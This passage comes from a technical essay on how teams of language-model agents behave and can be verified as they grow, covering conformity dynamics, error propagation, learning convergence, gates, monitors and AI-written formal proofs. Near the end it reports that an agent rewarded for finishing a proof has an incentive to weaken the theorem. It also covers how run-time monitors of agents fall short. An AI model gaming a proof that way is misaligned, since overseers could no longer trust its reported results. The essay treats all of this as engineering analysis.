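The number β is the majority force. When it is zero, agents choose either option with equal probability, and when it is high, they nearly always follow the majority. De Marzo says in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that all ten models followed this law, but the preprint reports GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception, which sometimes went against a small majority.

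For large groups, the mean-field equation has a lasting majority only if β is above 1. Unanimity takes more. An agent that sees a unanimous group still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). With β = 2 this is 1.8%, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter at any time and a group of 1,000 has about 18. For unanimity to be common, β has to be above roughly

½ log n,

which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the list grew. The critical size, at which the force was no longer enough, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Beyond the critical size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially, which in practice means never.

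The researchers estimated the critical sizes from how the majority force changed with group size. They also timed how long groups took to agree, but ran this test on GPT-4 Turbo only three times with 500 agents and once with 1,000. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so current models might well reach agreement in far larger groups.

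Even below the critical size, this convergence is weaker than what the format rules provide. No state is final, because the next agent to choose can always depart from the majority. The outcome is also unpredictable, since either letter is equally likely to win when the agents have no preference and start evenly split. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warns that the experiment doesn't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

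### Conformity against conviction

A follow-up study let the agents keep their preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 50 agents, nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. The curve needed one more number, the bias h:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2 in favour of format A. An agent facing an evenly split team picks A 69% of the time, and a large team that starts evenly split ends up almost entirely on A. But if more than about 72% of the team starts with B, conformity outweighs the bias and the team stays at about 94% B. If h is above 0.27 and β is unchanged, the team moves to A whatever its starting split.

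The experiments showed both patterns. Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards the first. When 70% started with the second, some runs ended with the first opinion and some with the second, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed with the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy. The formula predicted that a group could get trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers then tested 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with a 95% majority for the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly predicted which groups would stay with that opinion and which would return to the favoured one.

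Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect on a team's opinion. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and later left, but the ordinary agents kept the opinion they had adopted. For some pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough. An engineer who removes a faulty batch of agents therefore can't assume the rest will return to their earlier choice.

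In this study, the pull of the majority held steady or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias shrank. Larger groups were therefore at least as easy to trap. In the mean-field model, they also take longer to escape, because more agents would have to switch by chance at about the same time.

### Why the experiments disagree about size

| | What an agent sees | Options | Effect of growth |
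|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Its own last five games, with points for matching | Socially loaded words | The winner becomes more certain |
| De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia | Everyone else's current choice | Meaningless letters | The majority's pull weakens in most models |
| De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues | Everyone else's current choice | Mostly political opinions | The pull holds or rises, and the bias shrinks |

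What the agents read probably explains much of the difference between the naming game and the experiment with letters. A naming-game agent reads five past games whatever the population size, so its policy stays the same as n grows. An agent that reads a list of everyone has a different prompt at each population size, so its policy can change as n grows.

Agents in the two list experiments saw the same kind of list, so differences in information can't explain why the results disagree. The options differed, and so did the models. Newer models may be better at taking in a long list, and larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family. Miscounting seems a less likely cause, since the models in the earlier study counted longer lists about as well as shorter ones. But the two studies have no model in common, so comparing them can't separate the effect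 of the task from that of the model. Running Gemma 3 27B on the meaningless letters at several group sizes would be an easy first test.

Until someone does, a majority force measured with 500 agents is a poor basis for predicting what 10,000 will do if each reads the whole list. The limit theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that the policy doesn't change with n. A harness can avoid the problem by showing each agent a fixed number of randomly chosen other agents. One measured policy then applies at every population size, as long as the model and the prompt stay the same.

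## Systems that lose stability as agents are added

A team can become unstable as it grows, even when every agent behaves the same way at every team size. Suppose agents pass along an estimate of how many machines a job needs, and each adds a 5% safety margin. After 10 agents the estimate is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 times the original, and after 100 it is about 130 times the original. Each margin is reasonable, and a trial with ten agents would have looked slightly wasteful at worst.

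### Lines of vehicles

Engineers met this problem in platoons, lines of vehicles that automatically keep a short distance apart. A platoon is string stable if the effect of a disturbance stays below a fixed limit no matter how many vehicles there are. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) explains that in a string-unstable platoon, the spacing error grows without bound as vehicles are added.

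In *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) studied vehicles that each use radar to stay a constant distance behind the one ahead. They proved that this design is string unstable with any linear controller, meaning one whose response doubles when its input doubles.

Let g(ω) be the factor by which a spacing error that oscillates at frequency ω grows from one vehicle to the next. Very slow errors pass down the line unchanged, so g(0) = 1. Very fast ones die out, because a vehicle can't react that quickly. For any controller that keeps a single vehicle stable,

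∫₀^∞ ln g(ω) / ω² dω ≥ 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where errors shrink, so it must be positive at others, where errors grow. A better controller can lower the peak but can't remove it.

In the example, the peak is 1.21, for oscillations with a period of about seven seconds. An error at that frequency roughly doubles over four links. Over 99 links it would grow about 150-million-fold, although the vehicles would reach their engines' limits or collide long before that.

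One remedy is for the lead vehicle to broadcast its position. When each follower gives equal weight to the leader and to the vehicle ahead, the peak falls to 0.605 and errors shrink at every link. Seiler and colleagues prove that disturbances can still grow without limit if each vehicle instead reacts equally to the vehicles in front and behind. Another remedy, which needs no radio, is for each vehicle to leave a gap that grows with its speed, but this takes up more road.

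### Agents that hand on work

Suppose a file in format A passes through 100 agents, and each writes its part in the format it receives. If agent 10 mistakenly writes in format B, the next 90 agents do too. The gain from each agent to the next is exactly one, so the error neither grows nor shrinks. If every agent instead reads the format from the registrar's record, just as the vehicles all receive their leader's signal, agent 11 writes in A again.

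The comparison with vehicles is sound when an error has a size, each agent passes it on in proportion, and no agent checks its input against the original. Chains of estimates or budgets can meet these conditions. But agents also add errors of their own. The table shows the typical total if every link adds a new error of size 1:

| Gain per link | Independent errors, 10 links | Independent errors, 100 links | Errors in the same direction, 10 links | Errors in the same direction, 100 links |
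|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 4.0 | 411 | 12.6 | 2,610 |

A gain of 1.05 per link is hard to tell from a gain of 1 after ten links, but after a hundred, independent errors typically add up to a total 41 times as large as they would with a gain of 1.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, measured such errors in agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents updated a record 12 times, in 100 trials per design. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents made proposals and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticised each other's proposals and voted. The chain had ranked safest on a standard stability measure because it contains no loops, but its total error was 1.7 times the mesh's and 1.8 times the star's.

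According to Parks and Alharthi, every agent adds a new error, and the star and mesh partly average these errors out. (Those designs also used several times as many model calls.) But averaging didn't protect against an outside shock. When the researchers changed a number in the record by 15, the final number moved by an average of 444 in the star and 238 in the chain.

Many errors can't be measured by size, because a fact is either right or wrong. If each of n agents in a chain succeeds with probability p, a common approximation of the chain's reliability is pⁿ, which is 37% for 100 agents that are each right 99% of the time. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs against contracts, warns that this is only an intuition. Later agents build on earlier output, so their errors aren't independent and an early defect can grow. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large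 Language Models* (2026) notes that later agents can also partly compensate for earlier errors, which can make the approximation too pessimistic.

Errors also get harder to spot as they pass from agent to agent. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 false facts at the start of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, after a wrong number had been used in a calculation, then described in prose, then built into a conclusion. This is good evidence for checking each handoff as well as the final output.

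Giving agents more sources helps only if those sources don't share the error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that when several upstream agents repeat the same false claim, the repetitions reinforce each other. The platoon leader's broadcast works because the leader is the original source of the information it sends.

### Agents that learn from each other

When agents learn, influence runs in loops. One agent changes its behaviour, which changes what pays for the others, so they change too. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied n players who repeatedly play a game with randomly generated payoffs. After each round, a player updates a score for every action:

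new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff.

The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A high α means that players forget quickly, and a high β means that they strongly favour whatever has worked. If the payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of actions, learning settles on a single outcome only when

α/β > √(e(n − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

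The limit is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 52 for a thousand. Players in larger groups therefore have to forget faster or act less on what they have learned.

Below the limit, the choices of competing players either cycle or vary chaotically, without ever settling or repeating. Players whose interests align settle on one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they started. A cooperating team is therefore more likely to become unpredictable than to fail to converge.

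The evidence for large groups is theoretical. Sanders and colleagues simulated only two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. Real tasks also have more structure than random payoffs. Cursor's planners, which kept changing the same files back and forth, behaved a little like players stuck in a cycle, but nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

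### How much randomness guarantees convergence

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, give a guarantee that covers any game with a finite set of actions. Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent keeps a score for each action, much as above, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). T is the exploration rate, and agents with a high T choose almost at random. Let δ be the most that any one agent can change another's reward for an action by switching its own. In the continuous-time version of Q-learning, the agents' choice probabilities converge to a single equilibrium if

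T > δ(n − 1).

In the format example, suppose an agent earns one point for every other agent that holds the same format. Then δ = 1, and a team of 1,000 needs T above 999. With T = 1,000, an agent still chooses B 27% of the time when the other 999 all hold A. In the only equilibrium, every agent chooses A or B with equal probability. The probabilities converge to this equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but about half the files end up in the wrong format.

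The condition is sufficient but not necessary. This game has a single equilibrium whenever T is above (n − 1)/2. Below that, it has two more, one mostly A and one mostly B. (The agents then follow the S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues measured in language models, with a majority force of (n − 1)/(2T).) So the agents can agree only when T is too low to guarantee a single outcome, and their starting point then helps determine which format they settle on.

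In randomly generated games with five and seven players, too, Hussain and colleagues found that average payoffs tended to fall as the exploration rate T rose. In some games, agents that never settled earned more than they would have at the equilibrium.

The factor n − 1 appears because every agent can affect every other. Hussain and Belardinelli (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, found that when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, stability depends on the number of neighbours and not on the size of the team. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, turned this into a guarantee. Learning converges if every agent satisfies

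T > δ × (its number of neighbours).

In a ring, T needs to be above 2δ however many agents there are. This matched the simulations, in which the smallest T at which learning settled stayed the same as rings grew, but rose in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was linked to every other.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended this to random networks, in which any two agents are linked with probability p. The required T then depends mainly on the expected number of links per agent, p(n − 1). With 1,000 agents and p = 1%, the average agent has ten links. Allowing for unlucky networks, T must exceed about 34 times a payoff factor to guarantee convergence with 99% probability, compared with 999 times if everyone is linked. (The main theorem as printed omits the payoff factor, but the lemma behind it includes it.)

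In one simulated game, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for learning to settle among more than 150 agents when each pair had a 5% chance of being linked, but learning could fail to settle with only 25 agents when that chance was 75%. Agents averaged about 7 links each in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one.

### Checking each agent separately

These results suggest a way to guarantee stability at every size: find a condition that an engineer can check for one agent or one link, and admit only agents that meet it. For platoons with a leader's broadcast, Seiler and colleagues prove that if the gain per link never exceeds some g below 1, the combined effect of all disturbances is at most

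1 + (1 + g)/(1 − g)

times the largest effect that a disturbance can have on a vehicle's own spacing. For g = 0.605 this is about 5, and for g = 0.99 it is 200, for any number of vehicles. The theorem assumes that the vehicles are identical.

Small-gain theorems do the same for networks of different agents. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) shows that when influences are proportional, a network of stable agents remains stable if the spectral radius of its table of gains, which measures how fast effects grow as they circulate, is below 1. A simple way to meet this condition is to limit the sum of the gains from each agent's neighbours to no more than, say, 0.9. An agent with ten neighbours could then allow each a gain of 0.09, so it would react only weakly to any one of them.

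Noroozi, Mironchenko and Wirth (2020) point out in *A relaxed small-gain theorem for infinite networks* that conditions of this kind can cover networks of unknown size. The safety margin must not shrink as the network grows. According to *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023), some conditions that guarantee stability in every finite network do not guarantee it in infinite ones.

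*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea, contraction, to language models. In its model, an agent's new belief is a mixture of its neighbours' beliefs, with weight λ, and its own starting belief, with weight 1 − λ. Suppose each real agent departs from this rule by at most d at every step. The gap between the real team and the model is then at most λ times the previous gap plus d, so it never exceeds

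d / (1 − λ).

With d = 0.02 and λ = 0.8, the limit is 0.1 whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. The drawback is that the agents never fully abandon their starting beliefs, so two agents that start at 0 and 1 end at 0.44 and 0.56. A higher λ would bring them closer together but weaken the guarantee.

Limiting the number of neighbours is not always enough. Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg (2022), in *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics*, studied agents that must match each other's position, speed and acceleration but control only how quickly their acceleration changes. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be how strongly they react to differences in position, speed and acceleration. If influence runs both ways, the agents reach agreement only when

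a₁a₂λ₂ > a₀,

where λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the network is. In a ring, λ₂ falls towards zero as agents are added. With a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₀ = 0.1, a ring of 19 agents converges and a ring of 20 does not. No fixed settings work for every size. This is worse than string instability, in which the platoon as a whole can be stable even though disturbances grow along it.

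Agents that can directly change their format avoid this problem, but having few neighbours still slows their agreement. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) explains that λ₂ sets the speed of agreement when agents repeatedly move towards their neighbours' values. λ₂ is 0.38 for a ring of ten agents and 0.00004 for a ring of a thousand, so the larger ring takes nearly 10,000 times as long to agree.

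Tegling and colleagues show that a ring of n agents without a leader can stay stable if each agent's number of neighbours grows in proportion to n^(2/3). Each agent would then have about 22 times as many neighbours in a ring of 1,000 as in a ring of 10. Agents can also avoid the problem by comparing their own state with a fixed reference, not just with their neighbours' states. For a file format, the registrar's record is such a reference, as long as every agent can read it.

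## From a proof about a model to agents driven by language models

A registrar's record keeps a team steady only if the agents follow it, and nobody can prove that a language model will. The proofs so far all start from rules that determine what an agent may do next. A language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are rules of this kind because they fix how likely every possible reply is. But no verifier can use them in that form, because each reply depends on a transcript that may run to many thousands of words, and no computer can work through all possible transcripts. Flint and colleagues could tabulate their agents' behaviour because the agents remembered only five games, which allows just 1,365 histories.

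### An agent that may output anything

A verifier can avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the model and relying only on the harness for guarantees. The proof treats the agent as a component that may submit any text at any time, or nothing at all. Its conclusions therefore hold for any real language model, including one that has misread its instructions.

In the format example, suppose agents can't add files to the product themselves. They hand them to a gate, an ordinary program with four steps:

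1. If the registrar hasn't recorded a format yet, reject the file.
2. Copy the file to a place where no agent can change it.
3. Test whether the copy is in the recorded format. If it isn't, reject it.
4. Add the copy to the product.

The invariant is "every file in the product is in the recorded format". It is true at the start, because the product is empty. Only step 4 adds a file, and step 3 has already tested that file. The record never changes once it exists, so the file keeps matching it. This argument relies on no property of the language model or the number of agents, so it holds for any model and any n.

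Writing the proof out for a computer exposes details that are easy to miss. Without step 2, an agent could submit a file in A and overwrite it with B just after the test. The proof also fails if an agent can write to the product by another route or edit the gate's code. An empty file might be valid in both formats, and accepting it would break the rule that the product never contains both. The engineer therefore has to define the formats so that no file is valid in both.

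The gate can test only what a program can recognise. A file in perfect format A that contains the wrong customer's data will pass.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Google DeepMind project of this kind, in which a team of AI agents proved security properties of the reference code for Signal, a messaging protocol. The agents could write any proof, but the system accepted it only if Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, confirmed that it proved the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Apart from Lean itself, people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Ten times as many agents could have worked on the proofs without adding to the lines people have to trust.

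### Why a gate can't make agents finish

If every agent only ever submits files in B, the gate rejects them all, so the product stays empty and the invariant still holds. Agents that may output anything may do this, so nobody can prove that the gate will eventually accept a file.

Proving progress requires an assumption about the model. Suppose each submission has at least a 50% chance of passing, whatever happened before. Then the chance of 20 rejections in a row is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If 10,000 agents each need one accepted file, the chance that any of them still lacks one after 20 tries is at most about 1%. Ten more tries reduce that limit to about one in 100,000. Under this assumption, a large team needs only slightly more tries per agent than a small one.

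However, the assumption is about the model, and an average pass rate doesn't justify it. In Mehta's study, for instance, GPT-5 failed on some bugs in all five attempts. If one file in a thousand is too hard for the model, about ten files in a job of 10,000 will never pass, however often the agents try.

An engineer can sometimes get liveness from the harness instead. For instance, after five rejections, an ordinary conversion program could convert the agent's file from B to A. If the converter always works on files in B, every such file ends up in the product. The engineer could also weaken the promise to "within 24 hours, the run ends with a complete product or a report of what is missing". A verifier can prove this without knowing anything about the agents, as long as the harness and its clock keep running, but the customer may still get only the report.

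### One deviation in a thousand

A gate protects the finished product, but the agents may also have to follow rules among themselves, such as the pairwise format rules. If a prompt asks language models to follow those rules, they will occasionally break them. Suppose each agent deviates with probability 0.001 per round, independently of the others. The chance that nobody deviates in a round is

0.999ⁿ.

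Suppose that a deviation means switching from A to B without a reason, and that a round consists of n random meetings. If we add this to the mean-field equations for the format rules, a team that started on A will settle into a state where about 0.1% of the agents hold B at any time and another 0.2% are undecided.

| Agents | Chance of a round without deviations | Average rounds until a deviation | Average number of agents not holding A |
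|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1 | 30 |

To give 10,000 agents a 99% chance of a clean round, the deviation rate would have to be about one in a million.

Agreement is no longer permanent at any team size. Ten agents have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a deviation, and if they run forever, deviations will keep happening. So the convergence formula F G (all-A or all-B) fails with probability one.

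An engineer can replace the requirement of full agreement with a bound on disagreement, such as "at any moment, at least 99% of the agents hold A". With 10,000 agents, this bound is almost always met, because the number of agents not holding A usually stays between about 15 and 45. A team of ten breaks the same bound whenever even one agent doesn't hold A, which happens about 2% of the time. As a population grows, full agreement therefore becomes rarer, but the share of agents that agree becomes more predictable.

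Whether 99% is good enough depends on the task. Thirty misformatted files could make a product unusable, but if a gate stops them, the only effects are the rejected files and some lost time.

The harness can also apply the pairwise rules itself. If ordinary code stores each agent's format and updates it after every meeting, the language model can't break those rules. The model can still write a file in the wrong format, so the gate is still needed. Cursor's agents that failed to release a lock would have caused fewer problems if the harness had released it.

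### When the agents deviate together

The power 0.999ⁿ assumes independent errors, which copies of one model may not make. Take the opposite extreme, in which all the agents deviate together in one round out of a thousand. A single agent still deviates with probability 0.001, so testing one agent alone can't distinguish the two cases. For the team, they are very different:

| | Independent deviations | Shared deviations |
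|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean round, 10 agents | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Chance of a clean round, 10,000 agents | 0.00005 | 0.999 |
| Chance that most agents deviate in the same round | Practically zero | 0.001 at any team size |
| Typical result | A few agents are always out of line | Nobody is, until everybody is |

Over 1,000 rounds, a shared deviation happens at least once with probability 63%. After that, every agent holds B, and the pairwise rules keep them there because no agent is left to spread A. A bound on disagreement doesn't rule this out, since the agents all agree, so the bound has to specify which format they should agree on.

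Real errors probably fall in between. If only a tenth of each agent's deviations have a shared cause, the chance of at least one shared deviation in 1,000 rounds is still about 10%. Adding agents averages out the other nine-tenths but does not reduce this chance.

The gate's safety proof holds even when agents make the same errors, because it doesn't assume their errors are independent. The estimate of how long the work takes does assume this, so shared errors invalidate it. If 10,000 agents misread the manual in the same way, the gate rejects 10,000 files, and asking the same model to try again may well produce 10,000 more like them.

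### Tools that check workflows and plans

Existing tools mostly check the structure around the language model. AgentProof, for example, checks fixed workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Such a check might confirm that every path to "publish" passes through "test the format". The result holds whatever the model replies at each node, provided the reply can only select one of the listed paths. But the nodes are steps in a plan, not agents acting at once. The check also doesn't cover agents that invent their own tasks, as Cursor's planners do.

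The evidence for some tools is weak. Dantas and colleagues rate 12 of their 38 studies as having a high risk of bias, including the one on AgentVerify, another verification tool for agents. Their reasons include testing in a single area, not measuring how well the method works, and using a language model as the judge without known right answers.

When nobody has drawn the workflow in advance, a language model can try to write the formal model itself. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate written plans into a small state machine and a temporal formula, which a model checker then compared. The aim was to tell valid plans from invalid ones:

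| Model | Translations the checker couldn't use | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy when the model simply judged the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Both language models did better without the formal step. A person can inspect a formal model, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy. But some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan, so someone would need to inspect them. The test also used one plan at a time, each a fixed list of actions, so it left out most of what makes a team of agents hard to verify.

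Studies that do cover several agents mostly model them as one automaton, a single machine with a finite list of states and fixed moves between them. This works well for a fixed pipeline, but it also fixes the number of agents, so a result for one team doesn't extend to a larger one. The machine also has a single memory, so it is a poor model of two planners that each build an SQL package because neither knows about the other.

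### Outdated data in shared memory

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, kept the agents separate and studied what happens when they share memory. In Khan's model, an agent reads shared data, spends seconds or minutes generating a response, and then writes its result. The data may change before it writes. For example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting a flight booking. If the user then moves the trip to 21 June, the agent still books the old date, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

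Khan calls this stale generation and describes three related faults. A tool may disappear while an agent is planning to use it, an agent may build on a result that another later withdraws, and the effects of several tools may happen in the wrong order. The study combines proofs with experiments, and they support different claims:

| Question | Machine-checked | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Can the faults occur? | Yes, all four, with two agents, at most two shared items and at most four operations | Stale generation occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads |
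| Can a harness prevent stale generation? | Yes, with locks or with strict version checks | Locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Version checks added about 8% on one workload |
| Can it stop agents building on withdrawn results? | Yes | It did so in all 120 live sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan |
| Can it prevent the other two faults? | Yes | None of 1,000 test runs failed, while all 1,000 unprotected runs did. No live agents took part |

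The proofs consist of 274 statements checked by Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They also show that Khan's detectors report a fault exactly when the specification defines one. They rest on two basic assumptions about how the data is represented, and on Rust's locks working as the model describes.

The rates of stale generation don't show how common the fault is in practice, because Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce extreme results. The 120 sessions are weaker evidence than the proof in one respect, since a harness that failed in 2% of sessions could have passed them all. They do add some reassurance that the running code behaves like the model.

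Khan also found the problem in deer-flow, an existing ByteDance program that could silently lose one agent's update when another agent wrote at the same time. Khan reproduced the fault with the project's own test and proved that a fix removes it.

One of the proofs shows that a looser version check, which skips operations that write nothing, prevents stale generation if every agent writes something. An engineer could easily overlook that condition. When Khan tested the check on a workload where some agents only read, stale generation still occurred at a rate of 3%.

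All the proofs treat the language model as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A harness can enforce this by recording each reply and replaying it if the system restarts. Without determinism, a detector can show that an agent worked from outdated data, but not that newer data would have changed its answer.

Khan leaves liveness open, and it is likely to become harder to guarantee as teams grow. Suppose an agent needs one minute to generate a response, and a version check rejects the response if another agent has since changed what the agent read. If such changes occur at random, λ times a minute on average, each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λ). With one change every ten minutes, 90% of attempts succeed. With one change a minute, 37% succeed, and with ten a minute the agent needs about 22,000 attempts on average.

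The team as a whole still makes progress, because a check fails only if another agent's write has gone through. But a particular agent may never finish. Agents with long tasks are most at risk, since more can change while they work. Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks under a similar scheme, though nobody has shown that this was the reason. Splitting shared files into smaller parts would help, as would giving an agent a lock after several failed checks.

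### Monitors that check a run as it happens

A run-time monitor checks actions against a rule while the system runs. The gate is a monitor for one kind of action. Another monitor could enforce "no agent writes a file before it has read the record", and it would need to store only whether each agent has read the record yet. For 10,000 agents, a model checker has to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of these facts. The monitor avoids this state explosion because it tracks only the combination that occurs.

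But it establishes nothing about a run in advance, and it can't enforce open-ended liveness. Rules that involve several agents also require the monitor to determine the order of events on different machines. The simplest way to establish that order is to send all the relevant actions through one point, which may become a bottleneck.

Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In another study, agents completed few tasks both safely and correctly, even though most unsafe single actions were blocked.

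They recommend judging such systems by the share of tasks that agents complete correctly without breaking a rule. A gate that rejects everything would score zero on this measure, even though it is provably safe. They add that the result about blocked actions rests on one study and needs replication. They also rank enforcing safety over whole plans, not just single actions, among the most important open problems.

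A monitor can introduce new faults. Suppose a writer takes the lock on the product's index and then tries to add a file in B. The monitor blocks the file, and the writer stops without releasing the lock. The team is now deadlocked, even though every action that went through was allowed. An engineer therefore has to include the monitor in the model and assume it can refuse an action at any step.

### Proofs written by AI

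Proving a gate or a lock manager correct has required scarce experts, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the startup Theorem. Claude proved that compiled programs from 123 open-source libraries have certain security properties, and found bugs that developers had missed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

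Claude turned 239 fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, then checked Claude's proofs.

The theorems are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They cover the chosen entry points and don't rule out other bugs. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not verify. Here too, the checker guaranteed that accepted proofs were valid, but not that Claude would find a proof.

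For agent teams, two of the limits matter most. First, a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A converter that turns every file into B instead of A could satisfy a theorem that it exits normally. Normal exit is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, so comparing a few weeks with years of expert work overstates how much less work proof now takes. Second, the model treats each program as single-threaded (doing one thing at a time), but the typical faults of a harness come from many things happening at once.

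Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that verifying compiled code removes the need to model each programming language or trust the compiler. But people still have to trust the model of the machine, the definitions in the theorem and the proof checker. Keles wants to retire the phrase "formally verified software" because a proof covers only particular properties of a particular program. For example, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal project's proofs cover a compiled program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

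The most relevant case for agent teams is the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the SDK's code in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions in this harness code. Race conditions are faults that depend on the order in which things happen, and they are hard to catch by testing because they may appear under only a few orderings.

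Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real and call the result good news. But they object that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. When a language model reads a program and writes a formal version of it, that version is an interpretation. It may leave out an error path, for instance, and the proofs will still succeed. The theorem also needs review, because an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

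They describe a benchmark test in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd, a database that uses an agreement protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, the specifications scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the code. A language model that formalises a team's registrar might likewise describe a textbook registrar that never changes its record, even though the real one can overwrite its record after a restart.

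A bug report doesn't have this weakness, because a developer can check each suspected bug in the real code. Cherny's 16 fixes are worth having even if the formal models were inaccurate. Claiming that no bugs remain would require a reliable link between model and code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code by fixed rules, ideally with a verified translator. An easier but partial check is to run the formal model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

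Engineers know how to work on these problems, and a harness is a reasonable place to start. Its critical parts, such as the gate, the registrar and the lock manager, can be small, and their rules are easy to state. If proofs become easier to produce, it could become normal to verify these parts and reverify them after each change.

Proofs about the harness don't supply a model of the agent. The chance that a submission passes the gate, the rate at which agents deviate and the share of errors they have in common are not properties of the harness, so a proof that the software running a language model never crashes would leave all three unknown. A prover also can't check that an agent "understands the customer's manual", because that requirement has no formal statement. Until it has one, the estimates have to come from observing agents at work.

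## What testing can and cannot show

Each run of an agent team follows a single schedule, and the number of possible schedules grows very fast. If n agents take k steps each, their steps can interleave in

(nk)! / (k!)ⁿ

ways. The numerator counts every order of the nk steps, and the denominator removes the orders that would put an agent's own steps out of sequence. With ten steps each:

| Agents | Schedules | Time to try them all at a million a second |
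|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | about 5.6 × 10¹² | 64 days |
| 5 | about 5 × 10³¹ | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ years |

These counts overstate the difficulty, because many schedules have the same result. Suppose nine of each agent's ten steps are private work and only one accesses the shared record. The result then depends only on the order of the shared steps, which for five agents can occur in 5! = 120 orders. If two of each agent's steps access the record, there are 113,400 possible orders.

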